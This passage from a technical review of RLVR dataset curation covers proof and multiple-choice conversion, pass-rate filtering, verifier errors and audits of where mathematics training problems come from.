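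The dataset also has 200 new test problems, written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sheng and colleagues told 29 models to solve each problem with rigorous steps. One language model judged the final answer. Four other judges each checked the working for one kind of flaw: drawing a general conclusion from a few examples, skipping a necessary step, using rounded values where exact ones were needed, or miscalculating. The table shows some of the results.

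| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and no flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of all models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

On average, about 88% of the correct answers came with flawed working. A reward based only on the answer would have accepted more than eight times as many solutions as one that also required sound steps. It would also have ranked the models differently, since o3 had fewer correct answers than most models in the table but by far the most sound solutions.

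Skipped steps were the most common flaw, appearing in 85% of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. About 60% generalised from examples, the shortcut described above. Only 7% contained a miscalculation.

On human-labelled solutions, three of the four step judges were at least 91% accurate, but the one for miscalculations was only 71% accurate. It flagged so few solutions that its mistakes can't explain much of the gap. The limit on response length also lowered some models' scores, and o3 reached about 31% when allowed longer responses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models write proofs. They are better evidence that a correct answer to a converted problem reveals little about the proof.

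### Grading the proof instead

Some kinds of proof are much harder to convert than inequalities. With an inequality, one can ask for a constant, but no obvious number can replace a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *ProofVerifier* that methods for reducing proofs to checkable subproblems, such as IneqMath, are hard to extend to other areas of mathematics and to larger datasets.

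The researchers trained models to grade whole proofs, using 20,904 examples that each contain a problem, a proof and a judgement of whether the proof is correct. The judgements came from three language models, which assessed each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five assessments agreed. Humans also checked samples from each type of proof, and the researchers discarded any type on which the models and humans disagreed too often.

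Their largest grader judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. A curator who uses a grader like this can leave proof problems as they are, but the rewards will be much less reliable than those a rule-based verifier gives for numerical answers.

Training the grader brought back the guessing problem, because the grader judges only whether a proof is correct, and a random guess earns the reward about half the time. Yang and colleagues found that this could reinforce garbled or repetitive reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict, and that training could then collapse within about five to ten steps. They added another language model to withhold the reward from such responses. They also changed how much weight training gave to short and long responses, because early in training the grader tended to accept proofs with little explanation.

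### Removing the options from multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question is easier to convert because it already has an answer. The curator can remove the options and use the correct one as the reference answer. Albalak and colleagues did this for the multiple-choice questions that their filters had removed from Big-Math. They used Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model, in four steps:

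1. The model identified the important information in the question, planned how to remove the options, and decided what form the answer should take.
2. It rewrote the question according to that plan.
3. It judged the result. The new question had to make sense without the options, specify the form of the answer, and neither change, omit nor add information. It also could not have only a few possible answers.
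4. It made a final check that all the expected parts were present, such as the form of the answer.

One multiple-choice problem that converts well is to find the sum of the prime factors of 2010, with the options 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210. The new version drops the options and requires a single integer, which is 2 + 3 + 5 + 67 = 77. This rules out a lucky guess from the options and leaves the mathematics unchanged.

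The judging step rejected a question about which of two products was larger. The rewritten version required the answer to be >, < or =, which still left only three possibilities. Half of IneqMath's training problems have this form, so they would probably fail the same test. The two projects define a successful conversion differently, partly because Sheng and colleagues also check the steps.

Most of the questions did not make it through the whole process:

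| Stage | Questions left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions found | 117,018 | |
| After rewriting, judgement and verification | 88,983 | 28,035 |
| After the solve check | 48,698 | 40,285 |
| After Big-Math's general filters | 47,010 | 1,688 |

The solve check caused the largest loss. A small Llama model attempted each rewritten question eight times and the large one three times. Albalak and colleagues dropped questions that the small model solved every time and questions that neither model ever solved. They explain that when both models always fail, it is hard to tell whether the question is too difficult or the conversion went wrong. They don't report how many questions they dropped for each reason, so the number of faulty conversions is unknown.

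The conversion process recovered 71% of questions from the olympiad source, 63% from the US competitions in amc_aime, 51% from the forum and 36% from the Chinese school exams. It recovered only one of 1,277 questions from Orca-Math, the collection of synthetic word problems. Most of those were probably never multiple-choice questions, since the pattern search had flagged 1,174 of them and the language model only 111. A process designed to convert multiple-choice questions does little for ordinary problems flagged by mistake.

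Some multiple-choice questions depend on their options. "Which of the following numbers is prime?" makes no sense without the list. A curator could ask the model to name any prime number instead, but that would be a much easier problem.

### Keeping the options and improving the wrong ones

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that removing the options wastes useful material. Experts often base the wrong options, called distractors, on common mistakes. In the question about 2010, for instance, someone who forgets the factor 2 gets 75, one of the options. Guo and colleagues also point out that rewriting a question can change its meaning. They propose keeping the options but making the distractors more tempting.

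Suppose that a model's reasoning on a question is wrong. Guo and colleagues express the probability that it picks the correct option anyway as

$$(1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, s, is the model's tendency to prefer the correct option despite its bad reasoning, perhaps because the others are obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5, s is 0.6 and there are four options, the probability is 42.5%. Going from four to ten options lowers it to 35%. Keeping four options but writing better distractors, so that s falls to 0.2, lowers it to 22.5%. These values are only illustrative, but they explain why the quality of the distractors could matter more than their number.

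To test this, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with up to ten options each. They made versions with fewer options and used each version to train two small models by reinforcement learning. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when answering wrongly. The table shows accuracy on ten-option questions after different kinds of training.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
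|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Ten original options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Replacing the weakest distractor with a random one improved accuracy by 3 points for one model and nearly 7 for the other, while choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one added less than 1 point. A curator with limited time may therefore only need to remove the obviously wrong options.

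The number of options mattered mostly when it differed between training and testing, and results got worse as the difference grew. Distractors written by the model itself helped about as much as those written by a much stronger model, which suggests that most of the gain came from matching the format rather than from new knowledge. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model overfits to the number of options it sees in training. This is a drawback of keeping the options, since questions outside exams rarely have any.

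They also developed a method that repeatedly rewrites distractors to remove shortcuts. Training on the rewritten questions instead of the originals raised average accuracy on four medical datasets from 39.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 48.6% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline kept the original options, so this comparison does not test whether improving the distractors works better than removing the options.

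Whether a multiple-choice question can be graded without its options may depend on the subject. A mathematics question usually has the same answer either way. But if a medical question asks for the best next step in treating a patient, several answers may be reasonable, and doctors may word each of them differently. The options make such a question gradable by limiting which choices the model has to compare. Without them, a curator would probably have to use a model-based verifier or drop the question.

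### Turning expressions into integers

*DAPO* converted answers into integers when they were checkable in principle but awkward for a program to parse. The idea came from the AIME, whose answers are all integers. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c. A language model identified the form of the answer, rewrote the problem, solved the new version and gave the integer.

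The model still has to do the original calculation and then add a few numbers, so this conversion loses much less than the conversion of proofs. However, different expressions can lead to the same integer. For example,

$$\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.62 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2+\sqrt3}{3} \approx 1.24$$

both become 8. If the first is correct and a rollout arrives at the second, it still receives the full reward.

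This happens in the worked example that *DAPO* uses to explain the method. The problem is to find the smallest possible x, given that

$$x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113=0$$

The original answer in the paper is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer as k − m√n and requires k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. But the equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72 = 6√2, so the correct answer is 11 − 6√2, which also gives 11 + 6 + 2 = 19. The conversion has therefore hidden a wrong reference answer. By luck, a rollout with the correct answer still earns the reward, but so does one with the paper's wrong answer.

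A correct rollout can also lose its reward if the rewritten question is ambiguous. The number 6√2 equals both 3√8 and √72, so 11 − 6√2 could also give 11 + 3 + 8 = 22 or 11 + 1 + 72 = 84. The rewritten problem requires only that k, m and n be integers, not that the square root be simplified. Another problem in *DAPO* asks for k + m, where k/m is the volume of a tetrahedron. The volume is ¾, which gives 7, but writing it as 6/8 gives 14. Most models probably simplify their answers anyway.

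This ambiguity is easy to remove for fractions. *SBSC* (Singh, Biswas et al., 2025) converts answers to test problems in a similar way, asking for m + n when the answer is a fraction m/n in simplest terms. In its example, a probability of 1/5 becomes 6, which identifies the answer because no other probability in simplest terms has that sum. Larger sums produce more collisions. For instance, 20 different probabilities in simplest terms have a sum of 41.

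Most wrong answers will still produce a wrong integer, because the errors would have to cancel out in the sum to give the right one. The main danger is mistakes that swap two numbers, such as 4/3 for 3/4 or 2√6 for 6√2. The rewritten question can also give the model a hint. In the circle problem, the form k − m√n shows that a root is subtracted, so a model that had mistakenly found the largest x might detect the error. *DAPO* reports that the rewritten problems were satisfactory in most cases but does not count the failures.

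Conversion introduces these faults but also prevents errors. The rule-based verifiers described earlier missed 14% of correct answers on average, mainly because of differences in form, and integer answers avoid nearly all of these errors. If collisions are as rare as they seem, conversion makes the rewards more accurate overall. However, other teams that reuse the converted problems inherit its faults, because the original answer is no longer there to check.

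### The case for converting

Problems that aren't converted are usually lost. Albalak and colleagues were especially concerned about losing human-written competition problems, since the available replacements are often synthetic problems of uncertain quality. Their conversions added 11,750 questions from the olympiad, forum and amc_aime sources to the 39,303 from those sources already in the filtered dataset.

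The recovered questions are also about as hard as the rest. The small Llama model solved 51% of them less than 40% of the time, compared with 49% for Big-Math as a whole. This is partly because the solve check removed questions that the model always got right.

A converted problem can be useful even if it has a shortcut. A model that reaches the answer through a real proof gets the same reward as one that guesses it, so training can still reinforce good reasoning. But the model may come to rely on guessing if it takes fewer steps and succeeds often enough. Whether that happens depends on how often each approach leads to the right answer, which the number and difficulty of converted problems don't measure.

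Curators can screen for some of these shortcuts. *Prefix Sliding* removes problems that small models can answer without writing reasoning, a test that would probably catch the inequality whose best constant is 1. It would be less likely to catch the one whose constant is 3√2/2, because few models would guess that number immediately. A model allowed to reason can still find it by setting all the variables to ½.

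## What pass-rate filters exclude, and why

After the format filters and conversions, every remaining problem has an answer that a program can check. Curators then discard many of these problems because a model solves them almost every time or never. This step removed 92% of Mistral's remaining mathematics problems. The argument for it is based on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, and it applies to a problem's true pass rate. Curators have only an estimate from a few attempts, which can be zero even when the model can solve the problem.

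### Why training needs both successes and failures

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p, and that a correct rollout earns 1 and any other earns 0. The average reward is then p. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared reward is also p, so the variance of the reward is

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. GRPO learns only from groups with at least one success and one failure. In a group of G rollouts, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. The group therefore gives no signal with probability

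$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table shows this probability for different pass rates and group sizes.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Uniform groups provide no training signal but still use compute, and generating rollouts is usually the slowest part of training. *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which generation took 154 of 198 hours. *Magistral* explains that uniform groups also make the gradient smaller and more sensitive to noise, because they add nothing to the batch.

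Problems near the extremes are less useful even when they do give a signal. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, derive a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which compares the update's average direction with the random variation around it. For N rollouts and a pass rate below 25% or above 75%, the ratio is less than

$$4N\,p(1-p)$$

With 24 rollouts, the limit is about 8.6 for a pass rate of 10% and 0.95 for a pass rate of 1%. Because this is an upper limit, it shows that updates from extreme problems are noisy, but not that updates from medium problems are good. In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues added a notice to the preprint saying that they were investigating an issue and that its results might change, but they did not say which ones.

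GRPO partly makes up for the low variance of rewards on hard problems by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. This brings the average squared advantage to 1 in every group that mixes successes and failures, so hard problems are less useful mainly because they rarely produce such groups.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, observed this in a model with half a billion parameters. Hard problems produced a mixed group an average of 2.1 times per training run, and easy problems 5.3 times. When a hard problem produced one, dividing by the standard deviation scaled up its update about 17% more than it did for an easy problem.

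### What a few attempts can miss

A filter that tests each problem 16 times and removes those with no successes will discard about 85% of problems with a true pass rate of 1%, and 44% of those with a pass rate of 5%. Some of these problems could have been useful in training. Over five visits to a 1% problem, with 16 rollouts each, the model would have a 55% chance of solving it at least once, even if it never improved. Under GRPO, a lone success among the 16 rollouts would receive a large advantage.

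By the same arithmetic, a measured pass rate of zero is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a true pass rate of 17% on a problem still has a 5% chance of failing all 16 attempts. The chance is also about 5% for a true pass rate of 45% with five attempts, or about 6% with 50 attempts.

Chakma and colleagues studied 1,023 problems from the MATH dataset. An existing rule for selecting hard problems had excluded 218 of these because a model never earned a reward on them in at least one of five training runs. When the researchers later had a model attempt each problem 128 times, it solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

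They also studied how consistently a filter picks the same problems. They labeled a problem difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, then compared the sets that two evaluations of the same model would select. With eight attempts per problem, they estimate that only 63% of the problems in either set would be in both. The overlap rises to 73% with 16 attempts and 88% with 128. They extrapolate that reaching 90% would take about 242. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another dataset or model.

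When Chakma and colleagues split 128 attempts into four rounds of 32 and labeled a problem difficult only if it met the threshold in every round, the overlap was 79%, compared with 88% when they pooled the attempts. Curators who test problems repeatedly with the same model should therefore add up the successes instead of requiring a problem to fail each time.

### Four causes of a zero pass rate

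Even a zero from a very large number of attempts has several possible explanations:

- The problem is too hard for the model that attempted it.
- The reference answer is wrong.
- The verifier fails to recognise correct answers.
- The length limit cuts solutions off before they reach an answer.

In each case the algorithm has nothing to learn from, so removing the problem saves compute. But a curator can correct a reference answer, improve a verifier or raise a length limit, and the problem may then be ideal for training.

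A problem's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random from the DAPO dataset and had two of Alibaba's Qwen mathematics models attempt each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%. A curator discarding unsolved problems would therefore remove about 80 more per thousand with the smaller model. The answers are integers, so differences in notation probably explain few of the failures. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, though, and both models are from 2024, so newer ones would probably solve more.

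A wrong reference answer leads to a zero pass rate only if the model never gives the same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong reference answers into those the model can produce in its rollouts and those it can't. In the pencil problem, whose correct answer is 25, a stored answer of 26 would match none of the eight rollouts, so a filter would remove the problem, which would only have wasted compute. A stored answer of 143, the result of adding instead of subtracting, would match three of them, for a pass rate of 37.5%. Most filters keep problems in that range, so a pass-rate filter can leave in a harmful wrong answer, and training would then reward the model for adding instead of subtracting.

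Verifier errors can make an easy problem look hard. Suppose a model is right half the time, but the verifier accepts only a tenth of its correct answers. The measured pass rate will average 5%, and with 16 attempts the problem will look unsolved about 44% of the time. This example may seem extreme, since the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted 86% of correct answers on average. At that rate, the measured pass rate would average 43% and the filter would keep the problem.

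A verifier's average error rate can hide problems on which it rejects nearly every correct answer. If it doesn't recognise a certain answer format, it will reject every rollout that uses that format. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem. A correlation of 0 would mean that the failures were independent, and 1 would mean that the verifier failed on all eight or none. Part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. They also report that rule-based verifiers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

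The verifier's settings also affect which problems a filter excludes. Gupta and Joshi describe one audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers written in different ways. Two curators with the same problems and the same model could therefore keep different problems.

*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses to 95,000 Big-Math problems. Each response contained a boxed answer, but a rule-based verifier had rejected it. The paper found that 38.5% of the responses were correct, and that the verifier had rejected correct responses to 42% of the problems. Many of the problems probably had other responses that the verifier accepted, so far fewer than 42% would have had a pass rate of zero.

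When a verifier rejects a correct answer, it distorts the pass rate more on a hard problem, because there are fewer correct answers to count. Verifiers may also be less reliable on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. That verifier worked without reference answers, so the figures may not apply to the programs most curators use to check answers.

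The evidence on length limits is mixed. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, had a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt problems 16 times each, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. They then raised the limit to 42,000 for 256 of the problems it had never solved. In the main text they write that "a significant fraction becomes solvable", but in the appendix they describe the recovered share as small, and they give no percentage. The model might also have solved some of the recovered problems within the original limit if it had been given more attempts. Repeating the test at that limit would have shown how many.

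Chakma and colleagues tested whether the response length limit affects which problems count as difficult. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of unfinished responses from 9.6% to 3.2%, but it changed the set of difficult problems no more than repeating the evaluation at the same limit did. Their model was much smaller and did not write long chains of reasoning, so length limits could matter more for reasoning models. Bounhar and colleagues' reasoning model hit its limit on more than 15% of responses at the start of training.

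### Verifier errors in different languages

Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) found in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* that the same verifier can reject many more correct answers in one language than in another. They gave three models 80 grade-school maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, with eight attempts at each. They graded the answers with a strict verifier that required an exact match, then with a more careful program that recognised different ways of writing a number. The table shows the share of correct answers that the strict verifier rejected.

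| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Qwen3-8B was right on 75% of its Japanese attempts, but the strict verifier would have measured a pass rate of about 27%. In English, the true rate was 95% and the measured rate would have been about 83%. A curator relying on this verifier would greatly overestimate how hard the Japanese versions were, and might discard some as unsolvable.

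The verifier rejected 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B because of their formatting. Of these, 307 had angle brackets around the number, such as <18> instead of 18. Removing everything but the number would have made the verifier accept 95% of them. The other two models had different formatting problems, mainly in English, so no language had the highest error rate for all three models. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a plain number, the verifier's error rate became nearly the same across languages.

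Most published pipelines use more forgiving verifiers than this one, so their errors are probably smaller. They still matter for projects that train in several languages. Mistral, for example, translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages, although its verifier puts answers in a standard form before comparing them. The study also shows that a verifier can do well on a fixed list of test answers and badly on a model's real output. On a fixed list, the strict verifier's error rate was about 71% in all three languages, and large differences between languages appeared only when the models wrote their own answers.

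### How projects set their filters

Projects' filtering rules reflect different views of what a pass rate of zero means. For Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues treated it mainly as a sign that the reference answer was wrong. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 64 times and one with 405 billion attempt a subset five to eight times. They kept a problem if any attempt by either model matched the reference answer.

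This rule is lenient. A problem that the small model solves 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and one it solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance. But the rule also lets in wrong reference answers. If the small model makes a particular mistake in 2% of its attempts, a reference answer with the same mistake has a 73% chance of at least one match. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers can survive this way, and that the filter very likely removed some of the hardest problems even though their answers were correct.

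Big-Math has no general upper limit on pass rate, so users can choose their own range. The small model solved 29% of the final problems more than 80% of the time and 37% of them less than 20% of the time. It did best in basic prealgebra and worst in differential equations, discrete mathematics and abstract algebra. Removing the problems this model can't solve therefore also reduces the share of advanced subjects.

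Mistral filtered its problems twice because, it argues, the weaker first model alone would have classed many difficult problems as unsolvable. That model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers removed those it never solved or solved very often. They used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. This stronger model then attempted the entire original dataset, again 16 times per problem, and the developers removed the easiest problems and those it still could not solve. *Magistral* does not report how many problems the second pass restored.

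To filter out wrong reference answers, the developers then removed any problem where most of the 16 attempts gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. This catches some errors that a pass-rate filter would miss, but it can also remove correct problems that contain a common trap. If ten of the 16 attempts at the pencil problem gave 143 and the other six gave the correct answer, 25, the pass rate would be a useful 37.5%, but this rule would remove the problem and the model would lose practice on a mistake it often makes.

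For programming problems, Mistral repaired some tests as well as deleting others. When none of the available solutions passed a test but enough of them produced the same output, the developers assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared two models directly. Their dataset, Guru, has about 92,000 problems in six areas. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one from the Qwen3 family with 30 billion parameters each attempted every problem 16 times. Cheng and colleagues removed a problem in any of these cases:

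- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so it had little left to teach.
- The strong model never solved it, which they took as a sign that it was ambiguous, had a wrong answer or was unsuitable for training. Some problems, for example, require extreme numerical precision.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one. They suspect that in these cases the weak model had memorised a wrong answer from its earlier training.

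The last rule can remove sound problems by chance. If both models have a true pass rate of 50% on a problem and each makes 16 attempts, the weak model will solve it more often than the strong one about 43% of the time. The rule would then remove the problem, even though the reward varies most at that pass rate. Requiring a larger gap between the models would prevent most of these removals.

Cheng and colleagues added further rules for mathematics and science. They dropped a mathematics problem if the strong model solved it at least 12 times and was no more than six successes ahead of the weak one. They kept a science problem only if the strong model was at least eight successes ahead. The science rule was stricter because the data and the model-based verifier were less reliable for science. The strong model can't be eight successes ahead unless it solves the problem at least eight times,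 so the rule also removes every science problem that the strong model fails more than half the time.

The table shows how many problems in each area survived the difficulty filter.

| Area | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 23,700 | 18,100 | 76% |
| Questions about tables | 10,300 | 6,100 | 59% |
| Mathematics | 118,200 | 54,400 | 46% |
| Logic | 13,600 | 6,300 | 46% |
| Predicting what code does | 12,100 | 3,700 | 31% |
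| Science | 31,700 | 3,600 | 11% |

Science problems fell from 15% of the dataset to 4%. Some of the drop reflects real noise in the source, but a curator with a better verifier might have been able to use a looser rule.

Other projects can inherit these decisions. In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), Motif Technologies describes taking mathematics and code problems from Guru and filtering them again by the strong model's stored pass rates. It then had its own model attempt each problem five times and kept the mathematics problems solved one to four times. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% has a 59% chance of going unsolved in five attempts, and one with a pass rate of 20% has a 33% chance. Which problems remain therefore depends on the abilities of three models and a fair amount of chance.

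High pass rates are less ambiguous than low ones. If a model gives the stored answer 16 times out of 16, the problem may be easy, guessable or familiar from earlier training, but in each case it provides no training signal. It will probably stay easy, whereas the model may become able to solve a currently unsolved problem as it improves. Bounhar and colleagues therefore removed only the problems with a perfect pass rate and kept the unsolved ones. They also kept many moderately easy problems to discourage needlessly long answers.

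### Filtering once or throughout training

A fixed filter measures pass rates before training and permanently removes problems outside the chosen range, but those pass rates soon become outdated. Wu and colleagues sorted problems by how much they contributed to training and found that many moved between high, low and zero contribution from step 500 to step 1,000. A problem that was useless at the beginning could become useful later, and vice versa.

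The alternative is to filter during training. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which generates a full group of rollouts for each problem, discards any group whose rollouts all get the same reward, and continues until the batch is full. Mistral also drops such groups, in addition to its fixed filter. A discarded problem misses only one update and can return later. The disadvantage is that the model has to generate the rollouts before anyone knows whether they are useful, which is why *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* uses a fixed filter instead.

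Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation by screening problems first. The model makes a few attempts at a problem, typically four to eight, and generates the rest only if the first ones include both a success and a failure. The researchers report that training reached a given accuracy two to six times faster in most comparisons. Screening favours problems of medium difficulty even more strongly than dynamic sampling does. With four attempts, a problem with a true pass rate of 5% passes the screen only about 19% of the time, compared with 71% for a full group of 24. If rejected, it stays in the pool, and its chance of passing the screen increases as the model improves.

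HIVE, a method from Wu and colleagues, avoids most of the trial attempts by using a problem's past rewards and the model's uncertainty to decide whether to generate any rollouts. Repeated failures lower a problem's score, but never below a fixed minimum, so the model still tries it occasionally.

They also compared a fixed filter with several methods that update their choices during training. Across five models, the fixed filter's average score on six benchmarks was between 1.2 and 9.4 points lower than that of GRESO, which uses each problem's reward history, although both used about the same number of rollouts. Another updating method, which predicts difficulty with a separate model, scored within a point of the fixed filter on three of the five models. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that permanently removing problems can lower scores.

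The formulas at the beginning of this section describe one update with the current model, so they can't show how much is lost overall by excluding problems with low pass rates. If a problem's true pass rate is exactly zero, removing it changes nothing in that update, and if the rate is close to zero, the expected loss from removing it is small. But the pass rate can rise as the model learns from other problems. Chakma and colleagues followed 156 problems that earlier researchers had labeled unlearnable because the model solved them occasionally but barely improved. After 120 training steps, the model's pass rate on these problems had risen by 12 to 13 percentage points. This was about a third as fast as on the problems labeled learnable, so a curator with limited compute would still have a reason to leave the slower ones out.

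Whether excluding these problems makes the final model worse depends on whether the remaining problems teach the same skills. A problem's pass rate measures how much the model can learn from it now, but two problems with the same pass rate can require entirely different skills. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters and found that the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point, even though one filter removed over five times as much of the usable signal as the other. Their experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

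## What audits of the finished datasets find

Auditors count the problems in the released files instead of relying on the curators' descriptions, so their counts include problems that a filter missed or that came from earlier datasets. Their main finding is that most open training suites for mathematics draw on the same few collections, so problems that one curator excluded can be missing from many datasets.

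### Tracing problems to their sources

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, compiled 1,450,827 problems from 13 RLVR datasets and the older collections behind them. The 13 include Big-Math, the DAPO dataset and the mathematics problems from *AceReason-Nemotron*. With a method called ATLAS, the researchers looked for each problem's original source, such as a website or a competition, and not just the dataset it was last copied from. They worked in four steps:

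1. They read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset and stripped out added instructions, leaving only the question and answer.
2. They converted each question into a code that is the same whenever the text is the same, then went through the datasets in order of release. The first appearance of a code shows where a problem entered, and later ones show who reused it.
3. Some questions had no exact match. For these, they used a language model to find the questions closest in meaning and checked the candidates by hand.
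4. If more than 1% of the problems still had no source, they searched for missing source datasets and started again.

They attributed over 99.7% of the problems to 20 sources. The table groups these by the problem types that the researchers assigned.

| Type | Problems | Share | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 455,421 | 31% | synthetic_math (149,520), Orca-Math (125,311) |
| Word problems | 366,475 | 25% | Chinese school exams (342,217) |
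| Competition | 323,233 | 22% | olympiads (296,998) |
| Forum | 204,269 | 14% | Art of Problem Solving (107,244), Stack Exchange (97,025) |
| Mixed | 97,355 | 7% | rewritten Big-Math questions (32,227) |
| Unknown | 4,074 | 0.3% | |

The Chinese exams, the olympiad collection and synthetic_math together supply 54% of the problems. The 99.7% figure overstates how much is known about the problems' origins, because most of the "mixed" sources are themselves training datasets. For example, 5,294 problems have "dapo" as their source, which gives little information about who wrote them.

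The table also can't show how many proofs survived filtering. The researchers assigned one type to each source, so a proof and a calculation from the same olympiad both count as "competition". The pool also includes large collections such as NuminaMath as they were before the RLVR curators filtered them, so it contains problems the curators may have rejected as well as those they kept.

### How later datasets inherit exclusions

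Curators who start from an already filtered dataset also miss the problems it excluded, even if their own grader could handle them. To recover those problems, they would have to go back to the original sources.

The ATLAS study and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* used the same refiltered version of Big-Math. That version has 216,000 problems, so it leaves out about 35,000 (14%) of the original problems.

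Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, studied inheritance more widely, starting with 83 popular datasets for training language models after pretraining. They used language models to trace each dataset's sources from its documentation, which led them to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 links, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose datasets. The number of new mathematics datasets built on earlier ones rose from 18 in 2024 to 33 in 2025. The method misses any borrowing that curators didn't document, whereas ATLAS can detect it by comparing the problems themselves.

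Eurus-2-RL-Data, an early RLVR dataset, includes the multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath, rewritten without their options. Many later datasets reused the rewritten questions, which saved their curators a lot of work but could also have spread any mistakes in the rewriting.

Huang and colleagues tested whether multiple-choice questions are worse training material. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition problems from amc_aime, first with the multiple-choice questions as they were and then with none in that format. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 15.0 to 16.4, but nearly all of the gain came from one of them, AMC23. The paper's text says the questions were converted, while its results table labels the change "w/o mcq", so it is unclear whether the researchers rewrote the questions or removed them.

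By contrast, few later datasets reused the problems that DeepMath-103K introduced from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. He, Liang and colleagues (*DeepMath-103K*, 2025) chose this source because most existing datasets recombined the same well-formatted competition problems. They compared their dataset with several others and found that about 83,000 of its 103,000 problems appeared in none of them. Their test counted only nearly identical wording as a match, so it may have missed some reworded copies.

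Stack Exchange problems take more work to prepare, which may be one reason for the lack of reuse. Another may be that most of the datasets in the ATLAS study came out within a few months of each other in 2025.

The Stack Exchange problems that did enter had already been strictly filtered. He et al. started with 2.87 million questions, including some from NuminaMath, and removed those that overlapped with benchmarks or that GPT-4o rated below difficulty level 5. GPT-4o then discarded question types that a program could not check and rewrote conversational questions to ask for one number or expression. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 solved each problem three times, and a problem stayed only if all three answers matched each other and the original solution, if there was one. About 95,000 problems (3%) remained, and the researchers added 8,000 from another dataset. Reusing DeepMath would therefore add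 new topics to a training suite, but few new kinds of answer.

### Overlap with test sets

Huang and colleagues also compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items, meaning training problems that closely match a test problem. They counted only matches with a similarity score of at least 90%. Many more scored around 80%, especially rewritten multiple-choice questions, so the true number is probably higher.

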